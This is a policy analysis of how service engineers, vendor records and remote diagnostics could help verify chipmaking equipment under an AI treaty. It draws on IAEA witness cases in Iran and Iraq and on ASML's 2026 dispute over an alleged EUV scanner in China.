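In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) set out its evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Some of it concerned an unnamed foreign expert in high explosives. The agency had "strong indications" that his work had helped Iran develop a method of setting off explosives that is used in some nuclear weapons. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in the weapons programme of his country of origin. Inspectors read his publications and met him. The agency said it had verified through three separate routes that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, but the only route it identified was the expert himself.

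Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, used other IAEA documents to identify the foreign specialist as Vyacheslav Danilenko. He had worked for three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, then moved to Ukraine and started a business making nanodiamonds, tiny industrial diamonds formed in explosions. When money ran short, he offered his expertise to the Iranian embassy in mid-1995. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, the head of Iran's Physics Research Centre, contacted him at the end of that year, and Danilenko signed a contract.

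Iran eventually confirmed that he had been in the country from 1996 to 2001, but maintained that his work concerned nanodiamonds, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). His presence is about as well established as such a fact can be, though the date he left is uncertain by a year. A verifier could hope for similar certainty about a service engineer's visits to a fab, since these also leave contracts and travel records.

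### What he told the inspectors

The IAEA published no transcript of its conversations with Danilenko, so outsiders know his testimony only from secondhand accounts, which differ. In an Associated Press story published as CBS News' *Diplomats*, a diplomat familiar with the investigation said Danilenko had denied working on a large steel chamber for explosives tests at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and had thought he was only helping with civilian engineering. Albright and colleagues write that he told the agency he had lectured in Iran and built a cylinder for firing explosives, but not one meant for experiments on the spherical arrangements a weapon would need. He did not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes. According to LobeLog's *IAEA*, a critique of the agency's case, he apparently told inspectors that he had designed a large chamber for making nanodiamonds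 in 1999 and 2000.

These versions may be compatible, since he could have built a small cylinder in Iran, designed a large one on paper, and had nothing to do with Parchin. But without a record of the questions, nobody outside the agency can tell which cylinder he meant in each answer. A verifier interviewing service engineers could avoid this problem by asking about serial numbers and having each engineer sign the record.

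A second witness contradicted him. The diplomats told the Associated Press that Danilenko's son-in-law had told the agency the Parchin chamber was built under Danilenko's direct supervision. A nuclear expert identified the son-in-law as Vladimir Padalko, the director of Alit, the Ukrainian nanodiamond company where Danilenko had worked. In an article from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, translated by Worldcrunch, Padalko said he had explained to his visitors that nanodiamonds had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If both reports are accurate, his private statement was much more damaging to Danilenko than his public one, but the private statement comes only from diplomats who would not give their names.

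Danilenko had reasons to be careful. He was born in Russia but held a Ukrainian passport. Speaking to RFE/RL by telephone from Kyiv in November 2011, he called the agency's description of him "black PR" and said that Iran would not have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets. David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told RFE/RL that Danilenko could be in serious trouble under Russian secrecy law if he admitted passing on what he had learned in the Soviet programme. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations about a Russian scientist as incompetent and political.

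So governments other than the inspected state could also make this witness afraid to talk. A Dutch service engineer might likewise worry about describing a Chinese fab honestly if her visits there had broken Dutch export law, because she would also be admitting to the violation.

### Consent, place and legal power

In June 2010 the Security Council reaffirmed in resolution 1929 that Iran had to give the agency access to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it requested. That obligation fell on Iran, so it did little to help the agency reach a man in Ukraine. The agency mentioned no power to summon him, and he presumably met the inspectors voluntarily.

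Where they met is also unclear. Padalko told Kommersant that experts from the IAEA and the US State Department had met the scientists several times in recent years, and had inspected Alit's factory in December 2010. It is not clear from the article whether American officials attended the same meetings as the inspectors. If they did, Danilenko may have felt less free to refuse than he formally was.

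The agency also interviewed a member of the clandestine network that had supplied Iran with enrichment technology. This person said in 2007 that the network had given Iran design information for a nuclear explosive. The agency worried that the information was more advanced than what Libya had received from the same suppliers.

| Witness | Consent and place | Legal power | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
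| Danilenko | Apparently voluntary; place not public | None known | His publications, two other routes to the dates, and Iran's later confirmation |
| His son-in-law | Apparently voluntary; place not public | None known | Satellite images of a large cylinder, which cannot show who supervised the work |
| Member of the supply network, 2007 | Neither is public | Not public | Documents found in Libya, and files from computers that authorities had seized from the network |

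The supply-network interview had the best supporting documents, but even these did not show what Iran had done with the information. In 2015 the IAEA reported no sign of Iranian activities that it could trace directly to the network's weapon design. The witness may have been right about the delivery, but to prove that Iran had used the information, inspectors had to look for evidence inside the country.

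### Was there a chamber at Parchin?

Member states had told the agency that Iran installed the chamber at Parchin in 2000 and then put up a building around it. Inspectors had visited the complex twice in 2005, but the areas they chose from satellite images did not include this building. Someone who had worked there could have directed them to it. A service engineer could likewise direct a verifier to the right hall on an industrial estate full of similar ones.

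The IAEA used Danilenko's writings to check what member states had told it. It said that independent evidence, including one of his publications, had confirmed when the cylinder was built, its dimensions and how much explosive it could hold. Porter (2011) reported in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* that the American engineer Robert Kelley, another former inspector, objected almost at once.

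Kelley (2015) explained his reasons in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*. Danilenko's book, published in 2010, described a chamber that he was designing in 1999 and 2000. It did not connect the chamber to Iran, and it left open whether anyone had built it. Kelley thought that the intelligence about Parchin had most likely come from the book. If he is right, the agency was comparing the book with information taken from it, and the match in dimensions proved nothing. Any verifier who receives tips from governments without their sources faces the same danger. It could hear an engineer's story from her and again from an intelligence service that had also talked to her, and mistake the two reports for the accounts of two witnesses.

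Kelley also doubted that Iran could have built the chamber in the time available. The supposed chamber was 19 metres long and would have weighed about 200 tonnes, with some 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete around part of it. Few countries can make steel vessels of that size, and none could design and install one within a few months. No one had reported satellite images of the trucks and workers needed to remove it.

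Sources also disagreed about whether the chamber was suitable for making diamonds. SIPRI's earlier critique, *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, argues that nanodiamond producers need a chamber to recover the diamonds, whereas weapons developers can do without one. The diplomat cited by the Associated Press thought the Parchin chamber was much too large for diamonds. Albright relied more on who had employed Danilenko. Member states had told the IAEA that the Physics Research Centre managed undeclared nuclear work, and Albright found it hard to believe that its head would hire a weapons-laboratory veteran to make polishing powder. Iran said the centre prepared defences against nuclear attack.

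Albright also argued more specifically that a measuring instrument Iran tested in 2003 resembled one in a paper Danilenko had co-authored more than a decade earlier. The resemblance makes it more likely that his knowledge contributed to the test. It doesn't show that he brought the method to Iran for that purpose, because Iranian scientists could have read the paper themselves.

The agency got into the building in September 2015, more than three years after first asking. Its director general saw no chamber, only signs of recent refurbishment, an oddly shaped floor and an incomplete ventilation system. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Environmental samples did not support this, and new satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder was at the site in the summer of 2000. The agency said Iran's extensive work there since February 2012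 had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything.

Kelley wrote before the agency published these results in December. They weaken his suggestion that the whole claim came from a book, because a cylinder appears in a satellite image. They do not resolve his point about construction time, and the image reveals little about the cylinder's use.

More evidence came from an archive of Iranian documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organisation, matched photographs from inside the main building at Parchin to satellite images and concluded that the site had been used to develop nuclear weapons. The institute also judges, in *Taleghan 2*, that a second building there once held an explosives test chamber. The archive reached the public through a government hostile to Iran, and the institute, its leading interpreter,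 had already taken a firm position on Danilenko. The archive still makes an innocent explanation of the site harder to believe, but photographs of a building can hardly settle what Danilenko himself knew.

By 2015 the agency had become more cautious about his role. It wrote that, based on the information it had in 2011, Iran "could have benefitted" from him, whereas four years earlier it had cited "strong indications". It also concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear weapon, but it based that conclusion on far more evidence than one man's testimony.

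Purpose mattered so much in Iran because the same explosives can make diamonds or help set off a bomb. A treaty that required states to declare every fab would make the verifier's task easier, because an engineer's evidence that she had installed a scanner at an undeclared address would point to a breach, whatever the fab was making. If the treaty allowed fabs and forbade only certain chips, the verifier would have to establish what the fab was being used for, the same kind of problem the IAEA faced at Parchin.

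### German centrifuge specialists in Iraq

The IAEA had far stronger powers in Iraq after the war of 1991. Under Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991, its inspectors were to find and remove Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and they could search buildings and seize papers. But their early leads were poor because, according to a history in the IAEA's bulletin, national governments held what little extra information existed and passed on sanitised versions. One of the inspectors' first objectives was to trace a suspected programme to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges.

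German specialists had helped to build that programme. In 1987 Iraq bought part of H+H Metalform, a German maker of metal-forming machines. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the company supplied equipment, components and on-site expertise for Iraq's centrifuges and missiles. In early 1989 Bruno Stemmler, a centrifuge expert who had worked for the German company MAN, told his former colleague Karl Heinz Schaab that he was involved in a research project at the University of Baghdad. Schaab says he believed him.

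It is unclear whether the inspectors ever questioned either man, but they learned a good deal from documents and equipment. In September 1991 they seized papers at the programme's headquarters in Baghdad that described the work and named foreign firms, according to *Iraq's Bomb* (Albright and Hibbs, 1992). That December the agency, which critics had accused of shielding suppliers, named 13 companies, most of them German, whose products it had found. Its director general, Hans Blix, cautioned that his inspectors had only "identified equipment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *13 Firms Named in Probe of Iraq’s Nuclear Program* (1991).

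The caution was reasonable, because a nameplate shows who made a machine but not whether the manufacturer knew how it would be used. Nuclear Monitor's *UK technology for Iraqs weapon program* (1994) lists 16 companies, including Matrix Churchill, whose British equipment was found at ten Iraqi nuclear sites. All the manufacturers said they had been unaware of its use. One had heard that its machine would make "electrical components". Others had sold to innocent-sounding customers such as Baghdad University, or said they had not known that the goods were going to Iraq. Matrix Churchill's history shows that such a denial may be unreliable, but some of the others may well have been true.

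Documents also had gaps that only a person could fill. In a discussion published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalled that the team at first had a single design for the Iraqi centrifuge, which originally came from a German who had worked with the Iraqis. Some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make sense of its details. Two years later, Iraq produced a man who cleared up the confusion in five minutes. The inspector did not name him, but he was probably one of Iraq's own people, since Iraq supplied him. The German could perhaps have given the same answers much earlier if anyone had been able to ask him.

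Germany could compel its own citizens, but it investigated crimes rather than Iraq's programme. In 1993 a court convicted Schaab of illegally exporting centrifuge rotors, which was treated as a minor offence. According to exportcontrols.info, German authorities reopened the case in late 1995 after receiving new information about his activities, and in 1999 a court convicted him of treason. The timing suggests that the information came from Iraq, which had given inspectors a mass of documents after Hussein Kamel, the former head of its weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. If so, Germany learned about Schaab's activities from Iraq's documents, whereas a verifier would have wanted him to provide evidence about Iraq's programme.

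Schaab published his own account in April 2001, after his trials. In *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, Schaab (2001) describes himself as a skilled technician who left MAN in 1982 because he was dissatisfied there. His recollections are useful on how Iraq recruited people, but he published them about twelve years after the events and had a reputation to repair.

The lawyer who had defended both Schaab and the owner of H+H Metalform also spoke out, within the limits of his professional duties. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, he said he had decided to speak after learning how hard the inspectors had worked to find missile and nuclear equipment in Iraq. In remarks published by exportcontrols.info, he confirmed that the companies had supplied know-how, some of it secret, along with their machines. This admission would have helped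 the inspectors more in 1991, but the threat of prosecution gave the specialists a strong reason to keep quiet in the years when their knowledge mattered most. The kind of immunity that Henderson lacked might have brought answers sooner, though a home state might hesitate to promise it to someone who had sold secrets.

### From export notices to company tips

The Security Council later required Iraq's suppliers to report their sales. It called for a mechanism to monitor future sales to Iraq in resolution 715 of October 1991 and established it in resolution 1051 of March 1996. All states had to notify a joint unit of the IAEA and the UN Special Commission, which dealt with Iraq's other weapons, before their companies sold Iraq listed goods or technologies that could serve a weapons programme. They also had to report anything they knew about attempts to evade the system. Iraq had to report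 the same purchases, so inspectors could compare the two sets of notices and look for the goods in Iraq.

The Security Council's system of notices for sales to Iraq is probably the nearest existing model for a reporting duty on chip tools. It did not depend on anyone's conscience or memory, and a missing notice from one side would itself be a reason for suspicion. But the duty fell on governments and covered only future sales, so it could not force anyone to describe what German specialists had done in the 1980s. A version for fabs would need to cover service visits, spare parts and resales as well as new tools, or inspectors would lose track of older scanners. It would also need the consent of powerful states. The Council could impose the system on Iraq because Iraq had lost a war, but China and the United States can both veto its resolutions.

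After the supply network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan was exposed in 2004, the IAEA also began to seek information from manufacturers, through a programme called procurement outreach. Governments that agree to help put the agency in touch with companies that make sensitive goods, and the companies may tell it about purchase enquiries that look suspicious. Neither the governments nor the companies have to take part.

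An enquiry that a company turns down leaves no customs record, so a tip from the sales office may be the only evidence of it. Such a tip can also reveal a plan before any equipment has moved. But an enquiry shows intent even less clearly than a delivery does. The IAEA asked Iran about an enquiry for a specific high-speed camera, which is useful in explosives research. Iran confirmed the enquiry but said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it had never bought it. The agency did not disclose whether a manufacturer had provided the lead.

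Toolmakers could start reporting this way before any AI treaty exists, for instance when an unknown buyer asks for help restarting a second-hand scanner. They would have little to lose by reporting a stranger but much more by reporting a large customer, and under a voluntary scheme they could choose not to report that customer.

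## ASML's 2026 evidence that no EUV machine is in China

In 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, was concerned that one of ASML's EUV scanners had reached China. ASML had to show that this had not happened, which is harder than passing on a suspicious enquiry. It replied with a count of its machines and a description of how it tracks them. The dispute was not about an AI treaty, but it gives some idea of how far a vendor's own records, many of which come from its service engineers, could reassure a suspicious government.

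### From April to November

The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China in 2019, at the last minute and under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought an EUV scanner, but the machine is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

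Lutnick raised his concern with ASML's leaders in several meetings. After one in April, ASML began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg saw the document and described the dispute in a June story, which Hindustan Times published as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned*. ASML counted 314 EUV scanners operating worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It also claimed that it could automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connection. It said customers could not remove or transport a scanner without its help, because the machines need special handling.

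The Commerce Department did not tell Bloomberg whether it had evidence of a scanner in China. Several senior officials, speaking anonymously, instead claimed to have evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV scanners, along with components that could go into one. They refused to show proof because the information and its sources were too sensitive, and they would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete scanner.

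ASML denied this as well. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) quotes its statement that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Read literally, that wording doesn't rule out a part that fits both EUV and DUV scanners, or a frame that carries a scanner but is not used in it. Bloomberg took the denial to cover the transport equipment too, so the gap may just be loose drafting. A verifier would still want to agree on what such terms cover before asking a vendor to sign a statement.

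*Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, a July article by The Economist published in Hindustan Times, gives the most recent detailed account of the allegation. ASML had by then told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it had produced. It had repeatedly asked for the evidence against it and received none. Some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole scanner had reached China, but some believed related components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating.

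Since then the public argument has moved to the MATCH Act, an American bill to restrict sales and servicing of the older DUV scanners in China. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill's restrictions went "far, far too far". Meanwhile, American officials do not appear to have published any proof of the supposed EUV scanner.

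### Counting the machines that are elsewhere

ASML cannot search China for a hidden EUV scanner, so it argues by elimination. If it has made 340 machines and all of them are elsewhere, none can be in China. The most useful witnesses would therefore be service engineers in other countries, who see those scanners regularly and whom the Chinese government could not easily silence. An ASML engineer in Shanghai could only say that she had never come across an EUV scanner, which would not prove much.

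The argument works only if the list is complete. It is unclear how ASML counted scanners that were neither in operation nor decommissioned. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) includes a photograph from March 2026 of one partially assembled EUV machine at IMEC, a Belgian research centre. SMIC's undelivered scanner is also hard to classify. Both may well be among the 340, but a verifier would want to know where they were counted. The verifier could also compare ASML's total with a count that ASML did not produce, such as the number of mirror sets delivered by Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics.

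The 26 decommissioned scanners presumably send no data, so network monitoring can cover at most 314 of the 340 machines, or 92%. For the other 26, ASML would need something like a signed report from the engineers who took each machine apart, listing where the main components went. These scanners may deserve the closest attention, since a retired machine is an obvious source of parts.

ASML and several observers also pointed to the size of an EUV scanner. Liu notes that a scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes, and then needs extensive installation, calibration and service. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports ASML's view that moving one unnoticed, let alone operating it, would be close to impossible. This is a strong argument against a secret delivery. The need for service also implies that if a scanner were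 running in China, somebody with the skills of an ASML service engineer would be maintaining it.

That person could be a former ASML employee. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine had not yet made any working chips. ASML's list could be accurate and still omit this machine, since ASML did not build it. The American officials who spoke of EUV components may have had the Shenzhen project in mind, although they have not said so.

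In *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine they have never had, and that generating EUV light alone took his company 20 years. This is a reason to doubt that China will soon have a good copy, but it assumes that no scanner has reached China, which is the point in dispute. The Next Web argues that ASML depends on its export licence, and that risking it to supply one Chinese customer would be close to corporate suicide. ASML's management would therefore be very unlikely to approve such a sale, but this is less of a reason to rule out a supplier, employee or customer acting without management's knowledge.

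### From the scanner to the vendor's screen

ASML's claim that it would notice a lost connection depends on remote diagnostics. Press reports of the dispute do not explain how ASML's system works, but vendors of complex industrial machines usually collect data in roughly the following way.

Sensors inside the machine measure conditions such as temperature, pressure, vibration and light power. The control computer stores these timestamped readings. It also keeps an event log of every start, stop, error message, software change and module replacement.

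The machine sends these data over the fab's internal network to a gateway, a computer between the fab and the outside world. The gateway encrypts the data and forwards them to the vendor. It can also remove anything the customer wants to keep secret, such as the recipe (the settings for making a particular chip).

The customer normally controls what passes through the gateway. It might allow basic readings through continuously but insist on approving each session in which a specialist abroad examines a fault more closely. How much it has to allow depends on its service contract and, in China, on data law.

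The vendor's software compares the readings with the machine's history and with other machines of the same model. If a pump vibrates more each week, the vendor can send a new one before the old one fails. If the readings stop, the software raises an alert and someone has to find out why. EUV scanners communicate with ASML continuously, according to Tom's Hardware, so ASML would presumably notice an interruption within hours at most.

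### What the logs can prove

A verifier could use the serial numbers in such logs to identify the machine and its main modules, and the counters to see how much it has been used, in wafers exposed or hours the light source has run. Fault messages may record unusual events, such as a restart after weeks without power. Wear figures help check the other entries, because a badly worn part in a machine that has supposedly stood idle would suggest that somebody had changed the log.

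The logs are weaker evidence of the machine's location. A network address shows at best where the gateway is, and a determined customer could relay the data from somewhere else. ASML knows that a scanner is in a particular fab mainly because its engineers installed it there and keep going back.

A break in the data can have many causes, and data that keep arriving may be false. A state could secretly move a scanner and replay data recorded before the move. The vendor could catch a crude replay by requesting a calibration without warning, since a recording could not perform one. A working simulation of the machine would be harder to detect, but whoever ran it would have to keep the wear figures, software updates and spare-parts orders consistent with one another for years.

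Customers can cheat more simply by deleting entries at the gateway before the vendor receives them. Other machines may never have been connected to ASML, probably including some old PAS 5500 scanners.

### An invented year of lost connections

How often EUV scanners lose contact with ASML is not public, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each of the 314 scanners in operation lost contact twice a year. ASML would see 628 alerts a year, or about 12 a week. Suppose also that 95% of these interruptions ended within two days. Nobody could dismantle a 180-tonne scanner and set it up elsewhere in that time, so ASML could close the short cases quickly, provided the same machine reconnected. About 31 longer interruptions would remain each year.

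If someone stole one scanner during that year, the theft would account for only one of the 32 long interruptions. A government that treated every alert as a sign of cheating would make many false accusations, and a vendor that attributed every alert to network trouble would miss the theft.

An engineer's visit could settle the matter. Suppose a scanner in Taiwan stops sending data on a Monday, and the fab says it is rebuilding part of its network. On Thursday the resident engineer compares the serial number on the machine's frame with the one in its control computer, then checks the numbers on several large modules. She also copies the internal log, which the scanner kept writing while it was offline. The log shows 9,000 wafer exposures since Monday, and the fab's production records give about the same figure. She photographs the machine, restores the connection and signs a report, and the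 vendor closes the alert.

If the engineer found cut pipes and an empty space, ASML would know within days that the scanner was gone, but not where it went. If the fab refused to let her in, the alert would stay open and ASML could report the refusal.

Such a check would take perhaps an hour where a resident engineer already works in the fab, so twelve alerts a week spread over several countries would be manageable. The same invented rate across all 4,000 or more ASML machines in customers' fabs would produce more than 150 alerts a week, some from places with no resident engineer.

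The engineer can vouch only for what she saw on the Thursday. She may also be a local hire under pressure from the host state. A verifier could reduce that risk by choosing a few alerts at random and asking the vendor to send a second engineer from another country.

### Service reports, parts and plane tickets

Visits also create records that do not pass through the customer's gateway. The table shows how a verifier might use these records and the remote-diagnostics data. No existing agreement gives a verifier a right to either.

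| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remote diagnostics | Which machine is connected, how much it works and what has gone wrong | The customer disconnects the machine, or copies or alters its data |
| Service report | An engineer worked on a certain machine on a certain date | She copies details from an old report, or writes what the customer wants |
| Parts order | A machine is using up components | The customer builds up a stock or passes parts to someone else |
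| Travel record | An engineer went to a city where the vendor lists no machines | She went for training, a sales meeting or a holiday |

These records would be most useful in combination. According to Hindustan Times, ASML says that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. If they always do, each new part should match a service report and, usually, an old part removed from the machine. A fab that ordered far more parts than its wafer counts could explain would stand out. But ASML's order book would not show a component that a supplier had sold directly to China, one of the routes some experts suspected, so a verifier would also have to see the suppliers' records.

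The travel records of ASML staff could reveal a secret installation, because hotel bills, visas and expense claims would show a team of specialists on a long stay in a city where ASML had no known EUV customer. These records would not cover former employees like those who reportedly built the Shenzhen prototype. Only their new employer and the border authorities would know where they had been, and China controls access to its border records.

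### Locks against moving a machine

ASML's claim that customers cannot move a scanner alone means, as far as Bloomberg's account shows, that they lack the skills and equipment. The officials' allegation about transport equipment therefore matters, because moving a scanner without ASML would be more feasible if a Chinese organisation had obtained that equipment and hired people who had used it. The organisation would still need a scanner, and ASML says it can account for every one.

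Under a treaty, vendors could back up this practical obstacle with a lock. A battery-powered sensor would register when someone lifted, tilted or moved the machine, and the control computer would then not start it until the vendor supplied a code. The vendor would first send an engineer to confirm the new address, so a buyer of a second-hand scanner could not restart it without telling the vendor where it was.

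An earthquake or a clumsy repair might trigger such a lock and stop production. Customers would also worry that a foreign government could order the vendor to withhold the code. A state with enough skilled engineers might replace the sensor and the control computer, although it would have to run the scanner without the vendor's software or support. The lock would therefore work better against an ordinary reseller than against a government determined to equip an undeclared fab.

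### DUV scanners are harder to follow

ASML was unusually well placed to prove where its EUV scanners were because it is the only maker, the machines number in the hundreds, and they need constant attention from its staff. A treaty could not count on these conditions for most other tools.

Immersion DUV scanners, which print through a film of water to get finer patterns, are the most relevant comparison because Chinese chipmakers use them for advanced processors. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates that these companies imported 343 of them from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding imports to multinational companies' fabs in China. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but cautions that outsiders cannot reconstruct some of the group's figures from ASML's published accounts.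 The group estimates that the companies bought about 179 scanners of one model, the NXT:1980i, in 2024 and 2025 together. That would be more than two-thirds of the 260 immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide in those years.

ASML presumably has a better list of its own, with each machine's serial number and delivery address. But an address does not show whether the scanner is running or still in its crate. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A scanner in storage sends no data, uses no spare parts and needs no engineer. Its owner could move it to an undeclared fab long after the vendor last saw it.

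Once such a scanner was running, its need for service would give outsiders another chance to find it. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese fabs would get fewer working chips per wafer within 12 to 18 months. A state could therefore run a hidden fab for a year or more before it felt much pressure to admit a foreign engineer. According to IO+, the MATCH Act would end ASML's maintenance, software updates and spare parts for machines in China. This would make the scanners harder to keep running, but it would also end most of the visits and records that might help a verifier locate them.

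Etching, deposition and measuring tools would probably be even harder to track. They are smaller than scanners, a fab needs many more of them, and several companies make competing models. A truck could carry an etcher to a new site without much notice. Vendors such as Applied Materials and Lam Research could still list the tools they have sold and serviced, but one missing etcher would mean much less than a missing EUV scanner. A verifier might learn more from a pattern, such as several vendors losing contact with machines in the same city within a few weeks.

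### Why the list did not reassure Washington

The evidence came from ASML, the company under suspicion, so an official who thought it dishonest would have had little reason to trust its count, however exact. American officials told Bloomberg that they doubted ASML's good faith in general. They complained that it had hurried DUV scanners to China before a ban took effect, although those shipments were legal, and that it was helping the Chinese company SwaySure withstand American rules. ASML denied that it would knowingly break any agreement with a government.

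ASML had also not been told the full accusation. It could account for complete scanners, but it could not check a particular shipment of parts without a date, a serial number or a recipient. The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool* describes the company as trying to prove a negative, and says it is unclear what information would settle the issue. The American position had weaknesses too. Officials would not explain why, if the government had evidence, it had not taken tougher action, and Gore-Langton notes that Washington had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

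An independent verifier could help with both problems. It could receive the American evidence and ASML's list of serial numbers and addresses in confidence. If officials had the number of a crate or a component, the verifier could search ASML's records for it without revealing the source of the tip to the company, and Washington would not have to take ASML's word for the result.

The verifier would also need to see the machines, and a small sample would not be enough. If one of 340 scanners were missing, an inspector who checked 34 at random would have only a 10% chance of discovering it. For a 90% chance, she would have to check 306. A complete count makes more sense, and service engineers could make it practical. Resident engineers could all certify their scanners in the same week, with inspectors present at some sites. No one could move an EUV scanner between fabs quickly enough for it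 to be counted twice.

A full count would require the consent of chipmakers in Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere, which guard their secrets closely and which nobody has accused of anything. It would also not account for parts, so a verifier would still need the records of ASML's suppliers.

Some European officials and executives worry that Washington is using pressure on ASML to make it move more of its business to America, Hindustan Times reports. If they are right, even a perfect count of EUV machines might not have ended the dispute. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by stating in advance what a vendor must show to close an inquiry and how long the accusing government has to produce its evidence.

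## The alleged ASML offer to watch Chinese customers, and what service contracts permit

In 2023, ASML was already in dispute with Washington over sales of DUV scanners to China. Baazil and Koc, two former Bloomberg journalists, claim in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world", 2025) that the company offered to inform the American government about its Chinese customers. ASML denies making such an offer. The alleged arrangement resembles the job an AI treaty might give vendors, except that ASML would have done it in secret and for one government. Any vendor that wanted to do this would first have to check what its contracts permit.

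### The claim and the denial

According to Morales, in *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the Dutch and American governments agreed in January 2023 to stop sales of DUV scanners to China from September, with a full ban from January 2024. In the meantime, under an informal agreement, ASML would ship only a limited number of scanners it was already contracted to deliver. Baazil and Koc claim that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, sold more than that. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, reportedly warned Wennink that it was in ASML's interest to regain the US government's trust.

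The Americans also wanted ASML to stop servicing the machines it already had in China. 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, apparently a fuller copy of Morales's article, describes Wennink's alleged counter-offer, in which ASML would keep servicing the machines and its engineers would report on developments inside the Chinese companies. The article attributes the phrase "eyes and ears" to an unnamed senior American official, although the headline presents it as ASML's own proposal to serve Washington in China. The official may have put a vaguer remark by ASML in stronger terms.

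ASML replied on 20 November 2025 that any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf was "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It had already told the authors in writing that their statements were highly inaccurate. The company evidently meant to reject the whole story, including any looser arrangement in which it only passed on engineers' observations, because its spokesperson also told NL Times that the authors' portrayal was inaccurate.

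Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Baazil and Koc write that they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, on condition of anonymity, and that their important revelations always rest on several sources from more than one side. ASML did not cooperate with the book, but Baazil and Koc found sources inside the company.

Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, calls the related story of the broken informal agreement thinly sourced in *ASML deserved better* (2025). She also writes that Koc once admitted to her that the American government had deliberately leaked him the information for some of his earlier articles about ASML. This is her account of a private conversation and does not concern the alleged offer, but it suggests that some of the journalists' sources may have had an interest in embarrassing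 ASML.

In October 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked ASML about five shipments to Chinese companies with alleged links to the defence industry. ASML replied in November that it never shares information about other companies or customers. That was its answer to journalists, but it does sometimes report to governments. NL Times' *Chip machine maker ASML victim of data theft by former employee* describes how ASML told the Dutch and American authorities that a former employee in China had stolen the company's own data, because the theft might have broken export rules.

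Governments have also asked for information about customers. In November 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives sent five large toolmakers, including ASML, written questions about their sales to China. A Dutch member of parliament asked his government what it thought of this. *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Dassen and Klever, 2024) contains the trade minister's reply that ASML could decide for itself how to answer. The company would still have had to consider what it had promised its customers.

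### Contracts the public can read

ASML's contracts with Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC are not public. Other vendors post standard terms, but these do not bind every customer. Under Applied Materials' *Terms and Conditions* page, any separately signed agreement applies instead of the posted terms. Some buyers use their own contracts. In one purchase agreement for equipment and services, Intel had the seller promise it the lowest price charged to any customer. A chipmaker with that much bargaining power could presumably insist on stricter secrecy too, so the posted terms are best read as a vendor's starting point for negotiation.

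Two sets of posted terms are detailed enough to compare. Applied Materials (2025) uses one document for tools, parts and services. The American version of KLA's *General Terms* (2019) covers the company's products and services. KLA's *Time & Materials Services Terms* for Singapore also incorporate KLA's general terms.

| Matter | Applied Materials | KLA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | What the customer marks as confidential. If it says or shows something, it must call it confidential at the time and confirm this in writing within 30 days. The contract and the work under it are also confidential | What the customer marks as confidential, and anything it discloses whose nature makes the need for secrecy reasonably clear, including what it shows |
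| Machine data | The customer supplies data to support the service. The vendor may disclose them only if outsiders cannot trace them to the customer | No separate clause. Technical information about KLA's products and services counts as KLA's |
| Site access | The customer obtains all permissions that the vendor's staff need | The customer prepares the site and cooperates |
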